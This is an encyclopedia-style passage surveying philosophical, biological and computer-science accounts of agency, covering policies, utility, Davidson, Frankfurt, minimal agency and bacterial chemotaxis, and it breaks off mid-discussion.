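# What counts as an agent: degrees of agency in humans, animals and artificial systems

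## What is an agent?

An agent is, in the broadest sense, a system that acts within an environment, and agency is the capacity to act or the exercise of that capacity. Philosophers, biologists, lawyers and computer scientists apply the word "agent" to people, animals, companies, robots and programs, with slightly different meanings. Their uses share a contrast between doing something and having something happen. A person who jumps into a swimming pool does something. If somebody else pushes that person in, the body may move in the same way, but only the person who pushed has done something.

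The contrast between active and passive comes in degrees. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Action* describes a fire that burns a log as active and the log as passive, but ants that build a nest or a cat that stalks a bird as acting in a sense in which the fire does not. A tradition going back at least to Plato and Aristotle also sets apart what people do intentionally, such as making a phone call or knitting a sweater. Ludwig Wittgenstein posed the best-known version of the puzzle of what makes a movement an action when he asked what is left over if we subtract the fact that someone's arm goes up from the fact that they raise it. Whatever is left over is missing when a sleeper's arm goes up because somebody tickles it.

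Physics is not much help in finding the difference, since the same laws govern the jump and the fall. Biehl (2018), in *Formal approaches to a definition of agents*, points out that an agent is supposed to make things happen, but if the laws of physics determine everything, there seems to be nothing left for it to make happen. Biehl still thinks there is a real difference to explain. For example, regions of space that contain humans are usually far more dangerous than regions that do not. The obvious place to look for it is in how a system works as a whole. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, compare a sponge larva with a grain of sand that may follow a similar path in the same current. The larva swims towards light, dodges threats and finds a place on the reef to anchor, and the best explanation of its path includes that task, whereas the best explanation of the sand's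 path involves only the water.

### The loop of observation and action

To describe something as an agent, one first draws a boundary around it. The environment is everything outside the boundary that the agent can sense or affect, other agents included. What comes in across the boundary is an observation, and what goes out is an action. The action changes the environment, and the changed environment produces the next observation:

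environment → observation → agent → action → environment → …

Researchers in reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which systems learn from numerical rewards, divide this loop into time steps. As Barto describes it in *Reinforcement Learning*, the agent receives some representation of the environment's current state at each step and acts on that basis. One step later, it faces a new state that results partly from its action.

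A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action, given what the agent has observed. The usual notation, used in *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, is π(*a* | *s*), the probability of action *a* given state *s*. *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of Russell and Norvig's standard AI textbook, gives the example of a vacuum cleaner in a world of two squares, A and B. The vacuum cleaner detects which square it is on and whether that square is dirty. If the square is dirty, it sucks; otherwise it moves to the other square. Every probability in this policy is 0 or 1. For example, π(suck | A, dirty) = 1.

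A policy specifies what an agent does after each possible history of observations, but leaves open how the agent selects its actions. Any policy could in principle be stored as a lookup table with one entry per history. Russell and Norvig calculate that the table for chess would need at least 10^150 entries, while the observable universe has fewer than 10^80 atoms. A real chess program therefore has to work out its moves in a more compact way, and two programs with identical policies could do so very differently. Some accounts of agency are based only on the policy, while others also consider the process that produces it.

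A goal is an outcome that the agent's behaviour aims at. Goals divide outcomes crudely into success and failure: the taxi reaches the passenger's destination or it does not. A utility function is finer, since it scores outcomes by how much the agent is taken to prefer them, and so can rank a quick, safe ride above a slow or frightening one. Where an action *a* may lead to several outcomes *o*, an agent that maximises expected utility picks the action with the highest value of

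EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) × U(*o*),

the utility of each outcome weighted by its probability. Suppose the left arm of a maze always holds one food pellet, while the right arm holds three pellets half the time and nothing otherwise. If a rat's utility is simply the number of pellets, left is worth 1 and right is worth 1.5, so the rat should go right. If two extra pellets matter little to a small animal, and three together are worth only 1.6, then right is worth 0.8 and the rat should go left.

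An observer sees only which way the rat turns and has to infer its utilities. An agent also does not need to contain a utility function. Russell and Norvig show that their vacuum cleaner is rational if success is measured as one point per clean square per time step and clean squares stay clean, although its program contains only the rules for sucking and moving.

Goal-directedness is the extent to which a system's behaviour is organised around bringing about some outcome. Autonomy is the extent to which the system acts without outside control or intervention. Russell and Norvig use "autonomy" slightly differently, to mean how far an agent relies on its own observations instead of on knowledge its designer put in.

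### Three starting points

Philosophers usually use "agency" to mean the performance of intentional actions, so an agent is a being that can act intentionally. On the standard view of action, behaviour counts as action when the agent's beliefs, desires or intentions cause it in the right way. Jumping into a swimming pool on purpose is therefore an action, while falling in by accident is not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Agency* also describes a much broader sense, in which agency is virtually everywhere because anything that enters into a causal relation acts on something.

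In biology, the natural starting point for defining agency is survival. An organism must keep taking in energy and rebuilding itself to stay alive, and it does this partly by acting on its surroundings. This can serve as the basis for minimal agency, the least demanding form, which requires no beliefs or intentions. Its proponents attribute it to bacteria.

Computer scientists define agents with design in mind. They need terms for a system's inputs, outputs and purpose, and want the same terms to apply to a robot and a trading program. Russell and Norvig therefore define an agent as "anything that can be viewed as perceiving its environment through sensors" and acting on that environment through actuators. A person's sensors are eyes and ears, and the actuators are hands, legs and vocal tract. A program receives keystrokes, files and network packets, and it acts by writing to a screen, a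 disk or a network.

A room thermostat meets every part of this definition. Its thermometer is a sensor, the switch on the heater is an actuator, and the room is the environment. Its policy is to turn the heater on when the room is below the set temperature and off otherwise. The heat changes the next reading, which completes the loop. The definition doesn't require the thermostat to have beliefs, to learn, or to have any concept of warmth.

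Textbook writers have mostly accepted this result. *Intelligent Agents*, a university lecture by Wiggins, lists thermostats next to robots and people. *Agents Situated in Environments* (Poole and Mackworth, 2023) calls the thermostat an agent with preferences, such as for a pleasant room, and adds that it arguably does not know that it has them. The section *Agents* in the first edition of their textbook goes much further and counts the wind, gravity and a lamp as agents.

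Russell and Norvig intend this broad definition as "a tool for analyzing systems", not as a way to sort the world into agents and non-agents. They write that one could view a pocket calculator as an agent that chooses to display 4 on perceiving "2 + 2 =", but that this would not help anyone understand calculators. The words "can be viewed as" in the definition leave a lot to the viewer's judgment. Daniel Dennett builds a theory on a similar thought. His intentional stance is the strategy of predicting a system's behavior by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires.

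*Is it an Agent, or just a Program?* (Franklin and Graesser, 1996) proposes a way to distinguish agents from ordinary software. Programmers had begun to call their products agents, and colleagues kept asking what the difference was. Russell and Norvig's definition doesn't separate the two, because every program is an agent if its environment is whatever supplies its input and receives its output. Franklin and Graesser therefore require an autonomous agent to be part of an environment, sense it and act on it over time, pursue "its own agenda", and act so as to affect what it will sense later.

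They argue that a payroll program is not an agent. It takes in data about the world and puts out payments, but its output does not normally affect what it senses later. It also runs only once and then "goes into a coma" until somebody calls it again. A spell checker that waits for a command is not an agent for the same reasons, but one that corrects mistakes as the user types might well be. Agency also depends on the environment, so a robot whose only sensors are cameras is not an agent in the dark.

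Yet Franklin and Graesser acknowledge that a thermostat meets their definition, as does a bacterium, and remark that strange things happen at the extremes of a definition. The thermostat qualifies partly because they allow an agent's "own" agenda to consist of goals that somebody else designed into it. Their definition includes this very simple switch but excludes a complicated payroll system because it requires a continuing loop between a system and its surroundings, regardless of complexity. They concede that the resulting class is too large to be useful as it stands, and propose dividing it by further properties such as learning, mobility and communication.

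### Intelligence, consciousness, responsibility and acting for others

Agency is easy to confuse with intelligence, partly because people have plenty of both. *Artificial Intelligence*, the second edition of Poole and Mackworth's textbook, has separate definitions for them. An agent is something that acts in an environment. It acts intelligently when what it does suits its circumstances and goals, when it adapts as these change, when it learns from experience, and when it chooses well given the limits of its perception and computing power. The female sphex wasp, one of Russell and Norvig's examples, does poorly on this list. She drags a stung caterpillar to her burrow, goes in to check that all is well, and comes out to drag it inside. If an entomologist moves the caterpillar a few inches during the check, she goes back to the dragging step and carries on as before, even after dozens of such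 interventions. She acts, and not very intelligently. AlphaFold, the Google DeepMind system that predicts the structures of proteins, is a case of the opposite kind. It solves a hard scientific problem, but people do not usually count it as an agent, Chai and Railton observe, because it does nothing except predict. (A determined user of Russell and Norvig's definition could reply that printing a prediction is an action.)

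It is less clear whether agency can exist without consciousness. Drivers on a familiar road and jazz musicians playing a solo do many things without conscious deliberation, which philosophers call skilled coping. These examples show at most that a particular action needs no conscious planning, since the driver and the musician are still awake. A bacterium would be a stronger example if it really acts and has no experiences, but both claims are open to dispute.

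A moral agent is an agent that others can hold responsible for what it does. A cat that kills a bird has acted, but few people would say it has done wrong. Moral agency does seem to require agency, since it is hard to see how anyone could deserve blame for an act without having acted. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued in 1971 that persons differ from other agents in the structure of their will. A person can want a certain desire to be the one that moves them, and can care when it is not. This capacity may be what the cat lacks, but Frankfurt offered it as an account of persons, which leaves open whether responsibility requires it too.

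Lawyers use the word in another way. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) quotes the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an authoritative summary of the American common law on the subject. It defines agency as a relationship of trust in which one person, the principal, agrees that another, the agent, will act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control, and the agent consents. Somebody who sells a house for its owner is an agent in this sense, but a burglar working alone is not, even though the burglar acts. Franklin and Graesser point out that acting in place of another still involves acting, so the legal sense depends on the general one. Software does not fit the legal definition easily, because that definition describes a relationship between two persons. *A Systematic Approach to Artificial Agents* (Burgin and Dodig-Crnkovic, 2009) calls agents advanced tools that, unlike ordinary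 ones, work more or less independently of whoever delegated the job. A program that buys groceries for its user fits that description, though it is not a person.

### Seven examples

Most disagreements about agency show up somewhere in the following list.

| System | What comes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Rock | Heat, rain, a kick | It warms, wears away, rolls |
| Thermostat | The temperature of a room | It switches a heater on or off |
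| Bacterium | Chemicals in the surrounding fluid | It swims, feeds, divides |
| Rat | Sights, smells, tastes, touch | It explores, eats, presses a lever for food |
| Person | All of these, and language | Movement, speech, plans, promises |
| Chess program | The position on the board | A move |
| AI agent | Instructions, files, web pages, the results of its own earlier steps | Text, commands, clicks, messages |

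The rock serves as a check on definitions of an agent, since nearly everyone wants to exclude it. The chess program is highly skilled but acts in a tiny environment. AlphaZero, for instance, learned to play at championship level by playing against itself and found entirely new moves, but it can affect only the position of the pieces.

"AI agent" is the industry's term for a language model run in a loop with tools, memory and a task. A language model is a neural network trained to predict text, and usually trained further to follow instructions. OpenAI's Operator, an early example from January 2025, ordered groceries and booked flights by typing, clicking and scrolling in a web browser. Kolt compares language models to copilots, which produce something useful on request, and AI agents to autopilots, which take a goal, make a plan and carry it out with limited human oversight. Calling a system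 an AI agent doesn't show that it has agency in the older senses. Cheong, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *(No) Separation of Concerns*, warn software engineers that "agency" means something rather different in philosophy, where it concerns intention and whether an agent's mental states cause what it does.

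## Does acting require beliefs, desires and intentions?

Most philosophers who tie action to intention start from two works, Elizabeth Anscombe's *Intention* (1957) and Donald Davidson's "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" (1963). Anscombe and Davidson both explain action in terms of intentional action, and hold that to act intentionally is to act for a reason. Anscombe picks out intentional actions by a special sense of the question "Why?", which asks for the agent's reason. If someone asks why you went into the swimming pool, "to cool off" gives such a reason, but "the edge was slippery" does not. Agents can answer because they have what Anscombe called "knowledge without observation". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this means that people know roughly which movements they are making, and for what purpose, without watching themselves.

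Davidson thought that the reason for which someone acts must also be a cause of the action. The encyclopedia's entry *Action* illustrates the argument with Larry, who goes to Gus the Barber because he wants a haircut. Larry would also like a bottle of cream soda and believes that Gus sells it, but that isn't why he went. Either desire would make sense of the trip, so making sense of it isn't enough to make the haircut his reason for going. Davidson's answer is that only the desire for a haircut caused the trip. Philosophers who reject causal accounts can reply that Larry would have gone for the haircut alone but not for the soda alone. A causal theorist will then ask what makes that true if the desire for a haircut didn't cause the trip.

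The essay, which Davidson (2001) reprinted in *Essays on Actions and Events*, calls the pair of mental states behind an action its primary reason. One member is a "pro attitude" towards actions of some kind, which covers desires, moral views, social conventions and passing urges. The agent need not approve of it. Davidson's example is a man who has a lifelong yen to drink a can of paint and never once thinks it would be worth doing. The other member is a belief that this particular action is of the right kind. The standard view, in the form that later philosophers discuss, then comes to this condition:

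> An event *e* is an action of an agent *S* if and only if, under some description of *e*, *S* has a pro attitude towards actions of a certain kind and believes that *e* is of that kind, and this attitude and belief cause *e* in the right way.

The phrase "under some description" is needed to handle accidents. In Davidson's example, he flips a switch, turns on the light, illuminates the room and unknowingly alerts a prowler. He counts this as one event with four descriptions. He had a reason to turn on the light and none to alert the prowler, but alerting the prowler is still something he did, because the same event was intentional under another description. If somebody had shoved him against the switch, the light would still have come on and the prowler would still have been alerted, but the event would not have been intentional on his part under any description.

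Davidson first hoped to do without intentions as separate mental states, but later found intending the most basic of the notions and the hardest to explain. Michael Bratman gave what is now the usual argument for adding them. I may want clean teeth and believe that this requires a dentist, yet not go to one until I intend to. In the usual current version of the theory, a desire and a belief cause an intention, and the intention causes the movement.

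### The climber

Davidson also supplied the best-known difficulty for his own view. A climber is holding another man on a rope. The climber wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and knows that loosening his hold would do it. The thought unnerves him so much that his hand loosens. His desire and belief cause exactly the movement they give him reason to make, but he has not dropped his companion on purpose. His grip has failed, and that is not an action at all. Requiring an intention as well does not solve the problem, because the intention to let go could be what unnerves him.

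Philosophers call this a deviant causal chain. In a milder variety, the agent does act but gets the intended result by a fluke. In another of Davidson's examples, a man shoots at somebody and misses, but the shot stampedes a herd of wild pigs that tramples the victim to death. He fired the gun intentionally, but it would be odd to say that he intentionally killed anyone. A fairly natural remedy is to require that the result come about according to the agent's plan, which excludes the stampede. This doesn't resolve the climber's case, because if he had formed a plan, it would have been to loosen his hand, and his hand did loosen.

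Alfred Mele suggests that the intention must cause the action directly, with nothing in between. In the climber's case, nervousness comes in between. But every intention works through activity in nerves and muscles, so Mele needs to explain which intermediate steps are harmless. Christopher Peacocke, John Bishop and Michael Smith look instead at how the movement responds to circumstances. Someone letting go on purpose would open the hand differently if the rope turned out to be sticky, and would try something else if they noticed that a safety latch held the rope to their hips, whereas a trembling hand would not adjust in either case.

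This looks like the best of the repairs, but it is still open to counterexamples. A surgeon could read the climber's intentions and move the climber's hand to match, adjusting for sticky ropes. The movement would then be sensitive to everything it should be, but it is at least doubtful that the climber would be the one making it. The condition seems to need a further clause about whose sensitivity it is, and it is hard to write that clause without using the idea of an agent's control, which the theory was meant to explain.

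Davidson anticipated sufficient conditions for intentional action in an "optimistic footnote" to his 1963 essay. He later gave up on the project, concluding that nobody could state the conditions without using the notion of intention. Alvin Goldman proposed leaving the question to empirical science, but most later defenders of the causal theory of action think that philosophers still need to answer it.

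The climber example shows only that having the right mental states is not enough for action. Those states could still be necessary, and that is the question that matters for deciding whether bacteria, rats or machines act.

### The spider

Harry Frankfurt's paper "The Problem of Action" (1978) also challenges the claim that action requires intentions. A spider walking along the ground moves its legs. If a boy ties strings to the legs and pulls, they may go through the same motions, but the spider is no longer moving them. *Mind and Reality*, a lecture course, sets out Frankfurt's argument from this example as follows. The contrast between doing something and undergoing it is the same in spiders as in people. Spiders neither deliberate nor have intentions, so intentions cannot explain the contrast in spiders, and therefore cannot explain it in people either.

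One can challenge this argument in two ways. A later lecture in *Mind and Reality* questions whether anyone can be sure that spiders lack intentions, and points to research on spider cognition. A defender of the standard view could also say that the two contrasts merely resemble each other, as a whale's shape resembles a fish's, and have different explanations. But the spider on strings and a person whose arm someone else lifts do look like the same kind of case, which counts against that reply.

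Frankfurt proposes that action is behaviour whose course is under an agent's guidance. Carter quotes the definition behind this proposal, that behaviour is purposive when its course is open to adjustments that compensate for forces that would otherwise interfere with it. Guidance does not require constant effort. A driver coasting downhill who is happy with the car's speed and direction may never touch the controls, but the car is still under the driver's guidance because the driver would step in if it drifted. The opening of the climber's hand fails this test because nobody is in a position to correct it.

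However, purposive behaviour is not always action. The pupil of an eye widens as the light fades and adjusts to interference, but its owner does not guide it. Whether behaviour counts as action therefore depends on whether the agent guides it or a mechanism inside the agent regulates it. Frankfurt's definition does not explain why a spider guides its legs but a person does not guide their pupils. Buehler, in *Guidance of Visual Attention*, looks for an answer in empirical psychology. *The Guidance Theory of Action* (2021) argues that existing versions of the theory fail and recommends returning to Anscombe.

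That advice has some merit. Frankfurt objected that causal theories distinguish actions from mere movements only by what came before them. In his view, people who are acting are in touch with their movements while they make them. The climber presumably learns that his grip has loosened much as a bystander would, and on Anscombe's account this lack of direct knowledge is a sign that he did not act. It is unclear whether a spider is in touch with its legs in any such way.

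Causal theorists do not have to accept Frankfurt's description of them. *Frankfurt’s Further Objections to Causal Theories of Action* gives the example of someone swimming the Channel, whose intention keeps the swim going. If the swimmer gave up the intention, they would climb into the boat. An intention can therefore cause an action throughout its course. Once the standard view includes this kind of sustained control, it disagrees with Frankfurt only about whether the control has to come from a desire or an intention. It very likely does when a person swims the Channel, so the disagreement is over the spider.

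### Agents as causes

Some philosophers think that both accounts leave out the agent. They argue that if a desire causes an intention and the intention causes a movement, there is only a series of events in which nobody does anything. Roderick Chisholm concluded that agents themselves cause their actions, and that this cannot be reduced to a chain of events inside them.

Helen Steward extends the thought to animals. *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models* (van Lier and Muñoz-Gil, 2024) quotes her description of agents as "entities that things can be up to" and adds the example of a cat. It can be up to the cat whether it scratches the couch or pushes a glass off the table, but not whether it sheds hair. Steward accepts that an animal's nature and surroundings limit its options, sometimes very tightly, but she requires that some options remain and that the animal has the power to take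 one or leave it. A rat at a fork in a maze could qualify without having anything as elaborate as a reason. The account also works well for cases where the agent does nothing. Somebody who stays away from a party in protest exercises agency, though there may be no movement that a desire could have caused.

The usual objections concern what the agent adds to an explanation of action. C. D. Broad pointed out that a persisting thing does not explain well why something happened at one moment and not another. The climber existed all morning, so his existence cannot explain why his hand opened at noon. Saying that he opened it then because of what he wanted and noticed at that moment explains the action by events again. Mele also argues that the standard view never left out the agent, since a human agent is simply a human being who acts, and the desires and intentions belong to that human being.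 On balance, Steward's description is a good account of what people mean when they call a cat an agent, but a weaker explanation of how the cat manages to act.

### What a person has that a rat may lack

Other accounts set stricter conditions in order to identify what is special about people. In a 1971 article distinguishing persons from other agents, Frankfurt calls a creature a wanton if it has desires but no preference about which of them should move it to act. Dogs and small children are wantons, as Holton explains in the lecture notes *Frankfurt II*. An unwilling drug addict is not a wanton, because the addict wants the drug but also wants not to act on that desire. The addict takes the drug anyway, and so lacks free will despite having the structure of desires that makes someone a person. A dog lacks free will because it doesn't have that structure. Both still act when they pursue what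 they want. A rat that eats despite an electric shock may have two conflicting desires, but to meet Frankfurt's standard it would need a third desire about which of those two should move it.

Bratman adds planning. A person who decides on Monday to travel on Friday stops weighing up the alternatives, buys a ticket and turns down invitations for the weekend. The plan coordinates their decisions during the week. People also have policies about their own motives, such as giving no weight to a wish for revenge. Bratman argues that these self-governing policies can represent where the agent stands because they help to make someone the same agent over time. A rat may well remember and anticipate, but it is less clear that it could have a policy of discounting one of its own desires. Still, it is not obvious that only humans satisfy Bratman's account. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites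 Angelica Kaufmann's argument that chimpanzees plan well enough to do so.

Christine Korsgaard's *Self-Constitution* (2009) makes the most ambitious claim, that action has a built-in aim of making oneself into a unified agent, in addition to whatever the agent happens to be after. People do this by choosing on principles they can endorse as their own, while animals rely on instinct. On this view, a person who acts on every impulse is acting badly, whether or not the impulses are satisfied. David Enoch objects that someone could be content to be a "shmagent", who behaves just like an agent but lacks the special aim. Enoch was mainly attacking the attempt to derive moral norms from the nature of agency, but his objection also raises a fair doubt about how much it matters whether something is called an agent.

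Mele replies that defenders of the standard view never claimed to describe the best that people are capable of, so none of this counts against their view. They set out to explain intentional action, including action that is half-hearted, weak-willed or impulsive. None of this gives a reason to deny that rats act, either. Frankfurt's wantons are agents, and Korsgaard too holds that animals act, guided by simpler representations that resemble perceptions. None of the three should be treated as a requirement for agency in general.

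### Infants, animals and habits

Davidson thought that animals could not act intentionally. He argued that acting for a reason requires beliefs, that having beliefs requires having the concept of belief, and that having this concept requires language. Since he also held that every action is intentional under some description, it seems to follow that neither a cat stalking a bird nor a baby reaching for a rattle is acting.

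Hardly anyone accepts this conclusion today, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls scepticism about animal agency "moribund". One way to avoid the conclusion is to require less for having a belief. Hans-Johann Glock and others argue that some animals respond to reasons without being able to think about their own thoughts. A squirrel could, without obvious contradiction, believe there are nuts in the yard but have no beliefs about beliefs. Experimenters can also test whether a rat presses a lever because of something like a belief about what the lever does.

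The alternative is to stop requiring beliefs. Steward cites developmental research suggesting that people ascribe agency before they learn to ascribe beliefs, and infers that a less demanding concept of agency underlies the standard one. The research is about how people think of agents, which is weaker evidence about what agents are. A simpler argument is that babies presumably acquire the concepts of belief and reason partly by trying things and seeing what happens. If trying things already required those concepts, it would be hard to explain how anyone first acquired them.

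It is hard to tell which of these routes to take for a given animal. Kim Sterelny notes that a desire, which represents something wanted, and a drive, which need not represent anything, can often explain the same behaviour equally well. For example, either could explain why a thirsty animal moves towards water.

Human habits and skills challenge the standard view. A driver seems to change gear, check the mirror and brake without forming a belief and a desire for each movement. Philosophers influenced by Heidegger and Merleau-Ponty conclude that such actions need no mental representations, because the driver's trained dispositions and the road are together enough to guide them. They add that explaining each touch of the pedal by a separate belief would mean attributing an implausible number of beliefs to the driver.

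The standard view can account for much of this. Davidson never required that reasons be conscious. He gave the example of a cook who adds spice to a stew without thinking. He held that it is enough that the cook would have reasoned from the desire for a better taste if aware of it. A skilled driver's movements can run on stored motor routines, but an intention to drive home starts those routines. The encyclopedia's entry *Agency* notes that skilled coping rarely happens in an "intentional vacuum". A goalkeeper's dive may be nearly as fast as a blink, but unlike a blink, it serves an intention, namely to keep the ball out.

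Slips are harder for the causal theory to explain. Suppose someone driving to the shops on a Saturday takes the turning to the office instead. Felletti, whose doctoral dissertation uses such slips to argue against the theory, explains habitual actions by dispositions that familiar situations trigger, with no need for a motive. Davidson could answer that the driver intentionally turned the wheel and only unintentionally headed for work. But the intention to reach the shops does not explain a turn in the other direction, and it is not clear what other attitude does. Idle movements such as drumming one's fingers raise the same problem. Davidson says that doing something "for no reason" means having no reason beyond wanting to do it. One can always credit the drummer with a desire to drum, but then the desire seems to have been added just to save the theory.

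The standard view does fairly well on these tests as an account of planned and purposeful human action, but much less well as a condition on all action. Its defenders can accept this result, since the encyclopedia suggests reading the view as a theory of one central kind of agency, which leaves room for more basic kinds that need no mental representations.

### Is human agency the right model?

That more modest reading does not satisfy everyone. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil argue that traditional accounts are unsuitable for judging machines because they take human agency as the standard for all agency. An account that starts with people giving reasons will naturally define agency in terms of reasons. Other agents then look like incomplete humans, and it becomes hard to ask whether something could act in a quite different way.

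The opposing worry is that a looser concept counts too many things as agents. Longin (2020), in *Towards a Middle-Ground Theory of Agency for Artificial Intelligence*, credits the standard view with the clear advantage of separating action, which certain mental states produce, from behaviour that has a purely material explanation. He argues that if an agent only has to be distinct from its environment and influence it in pursuit of some goal, then every AI system qualifies, because people program all of them to do something. The looser concept would therefore not distinguish diagnostic software from a humanoid robot. But in his opinion the standard view excludes all AI systems just as indiscriminately, so he proposes a concept of agency with degrees.

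The line between action and mere behaviour is worth keeping, but it can be drawn without appealing to mental states. Frankfurt draws one that doesn't mention beliefs, and it excludes his spider on strings. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil offer another. For them, what an agent does next always depends on what it has individually learned and achieved, its repertoire of possible responses, and its environment, and its actions and goals in turn alter all of these. A cat meets this condition, but an electric door does not. They also exclude single-celled organisms, whose reactions to light seem to depend on the kind of organism rather than the individual's past. One may disagree with them about microbes, but their concept of agency is not so broad that it includes everything.

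Swanepoel (2021) applies the stricter standard to AI. She argues that agents must be able to act with intent, which requires mental states such as beliefs and desires, and that AI systems are not agents because they lack these states. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil reply that the same requirement would exclude most animals. This objection works only against someone who agrees with Davidson that animals lack beliefs. Anyone who thinks rats have beliefs can keep the requirement and still deny that a chess program meets it.

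A more direct reply is to question whether the machine lacks these states. The encyclopedia entry *Agency* says that if having beliefs and desires just means behaving in a way that ascriptions of belief and desire successfully predict, there is no obvious obstacle to ascribing them to artificial systems. Most defenders of the standard view also require internal states that really represent the world. Longin argues that AI systems don't meet this requirement because their developers put the representations in from outside. That is true of a program whose rules were written by hand, but it doesn't fit systems that learn, which by Longin's own account develop internal representations of the world for themselves. The fact that people built these systems doesn't settle whether any of those representations amount to beliefs.

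Elena Popa's *Human Goals Are Constitutive of Agency in Artificial Intelligence* (2021) allows that AI systems can be autonomous in the sense of identifying and pursuing goals, but objects that they rely on the human goals and values that went into their design. Popa argues that this reliance makes them dependent on human agents and unfit to bear moral responsibility. One reply is that a system can act on a goal regardless of where the goal came from. An employee working on somebody else's project is still acting. Popa could respond that the employee agreed to the job, but a rat looking for food also acts, and it never agreed to the goal that natural selection gave it. Popa's argument is much stronger on responsibility, which depends heavily on who chose the goal and who could have chosen differently. An AI system could act without being to blame for what it does, as a cat does when it kills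 a bird.

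## Can a bacterium or a thermostat act?

If action requires neither beliefs nor intentions, something else must distinguish a bacterium that swims towards food from a grain of sand that drifts there. Theories of minimal agency try to identify this difference. Thermostats make this harder because, like bacteria, they measure something in their surroundings and switch something on or off in response, but few people think that they really act.

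### How a bacterium finds food

The gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* is about two thousandths of a millimetre long. It swims with several thin filaments called flagella, each turned by a rotary motor at its base. While the motors turn counterclockwise, the flagella form a bundle and push the cell in a fairly straight line, typically for about a second. When some of the motors reverse, the bundle comes apart and the cell tumbles for about a tenth of a second. It then swims in a new, largely random direction.

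The cell compares the current concentration of food with the recent concentration, because it cannot steer towards food and is too short to compare the concentrations at its two ends reliably. When receptors on its surface bind an attractant, such as the amino acid aspartate, they suppress an internal signal that makes the motors reverse, so the cell tumbles less. Meanwhile, slower enzymes attach small chemical tags to the receptors, which gradually bring the signal back to its usual level. The tags serve as a memory because they reflect the concentration over the last few seconds, whereas the binding reflects the concentration now.

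If the concentration is rising, the binding stays ahead of the tags, and the cell swims for longer before it tumbles. If the concentration is steady, the two cancel out and the cell tumbles at its normal rate, however much aspartate is present. Runs towards the food therefore last longer on average than runs away from it, and the cell gradually reaches it. Biologists call movement guided by chemicals chemotaxis.

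### Individuality, asymmetry and norms

Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde give the best-known account of minimal agency in *Defining Agency* (2009). They start from a description they expect nobody to dispute: an agent is a system that does something by itself, according to certain goals or norms, in a particular environment. They draw three conditions for agency from this description, each necessary and together meant to be sufficient.

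The first condition is individuality, which means that the system must distinguish itself from its surroundings. A desk, a lamp and a computer make up a "workplace" only because somebody finds it useful to group them. If every agent needed an observer to draw its boundary, that observer, also an agent, would need another, and so on. A bacterium avoids this regress because its chemical reactions build the membrane that holds them together. More generally, an individual is a network of processes in which each process depends on at least one other, enables at least one other, and would eventually stop if isolated.

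Interactional asymmetry, the second condition, requires the system to be a source of its activity. This turns out to be surprisingly hard to define. One could say that an agent supplies the energy for what it does, but a gliding bird lets the wind do nearly all the work. One could look for statistical evidence that changes in the system come before changes in its environment, but apart from a split second at the start, someone who dives off a cliff moves much like someone who falls off it. Barandiaran and colleagues settle for the weaker idea that an agent modulates its interaction with the environment. They write *S* for the state of the system, *E* for the state of the environment, and *Q* for the conditions under which the two affect each other:

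d*S*/d*t* = *F*(*S*, *E*; *Q*)

d*E*/d*t* = *G*(*S*, *E*; *Q*)

Δ*p* = *H*(*S*), during some interval *T*, where *p* is part of *Q*

The first two equations are symmetrical, since each side affects the other. The third adds an asymmetry, because the system temporarily changes some of the conditions of the interaction itself. The diver does this by using leg muscles to go from standing on rock to falling through air, after which gravity takes over. The bacterium does it by changing how often its flagella reverse. One weakness, acknowledged in the paper, is that a modeller can often choose whether to treat a quantity as a condition or as an ordinary variable. Some critics go further and hold that all such conditions depend on a reference frame, meaning the prior choices of boundary, variables and norms.

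The third condition is normativity. A Parkinson's tremor comes from the person's own body, but it isn't an action, because it doesn't serve any of the person's goals or norms. A norm here is a standard that a system can fail to meet, as a bacterium can fail to find food. The law of gravity isn't a norm for planets, because they can't fail to obey it. The norm must also come from the system itself. A living thing's norms do, because it is precarious, meaning that it will fall apart unless certain processes continue. Some conditions are therefore good for it and others bad, whatever an observer may think.

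The paper applies the conditions to five cases:

| Case | Is it an individual? | Is it the source of the interaction? | Does the interaction serve its own norm? | Is it acting? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas in a container | No | No | No | No |
| Cell undergoing passive osmosis | Yes | No | Yes, if this benefits the cell | No |
| Person with a Parkinson's tremor | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Kitten warmed by its mother | Yes | No | Yes | No |
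| Bacterium whose chemotaxis depends on its metabolism | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

These verdicts apply to particular interactions. The kitten isn't acting when its mother warms it, but it may be acting a minute later when it crawls towards her.

Barandiaran and colleagues add that agency extends through time and space, in ways that can look very different to the agent and to an observer. Any system that corrects for disturbances needs some delay between a disturbance and its effects to have time to respond. We see a bacterium moving through a cloud of nutrients, but the bacterium has access only to one quantity that rises and falls as its flagella turn, and nothing in the cell registers where it is. According to one proposal, honeybees find their way back to the hive by restoring a remembered sequence of views, which would give them an order of places but no distances. Other animals do use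 distances, and people can also think about space and time with symbols such as maps and calendars. On this view, agency becomes more complex largely by extending further in space and time.

The paper does not discuss thermostats, but its conditions can be applied to them. A thermostat fails on individuality because its sensor, switch and casing do not build or repair one another, and it could lie unused in a drawer for years and remain the same thermostat. It comes closest to meeting the asymmetry condition, because it changes the flow of heat into the room by opening and closing a circuit, although strictly the condition applies only to something that is already an individual. It fails on normativity because the target of 20 degrees is the householder's. If the heater breaks and the room gets cold, things have gone wrong for the householder, not for the thermostat. A rock fails on asymmetry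 as well, because it doesn't modulate anything.

### Swimming towards useless chemicals

The bacterium in the table has chemotaxis that depends on its metabolism. It responds to the state of its own energy supply, so a chemical attracts it only if it helps. Some bacteria rely heavily on this kind of chemotaxis, and *E. coli* uses it to some extent, but in most *E. coli* chemotaxis the receptors respond to a molecule whether or not it benefits the cell. In the 1960s, the biochemist Julius Adler found that mutants unable to digest the sugar galactose still swam towards it, and that normal cells swam towards some substances they could not use.

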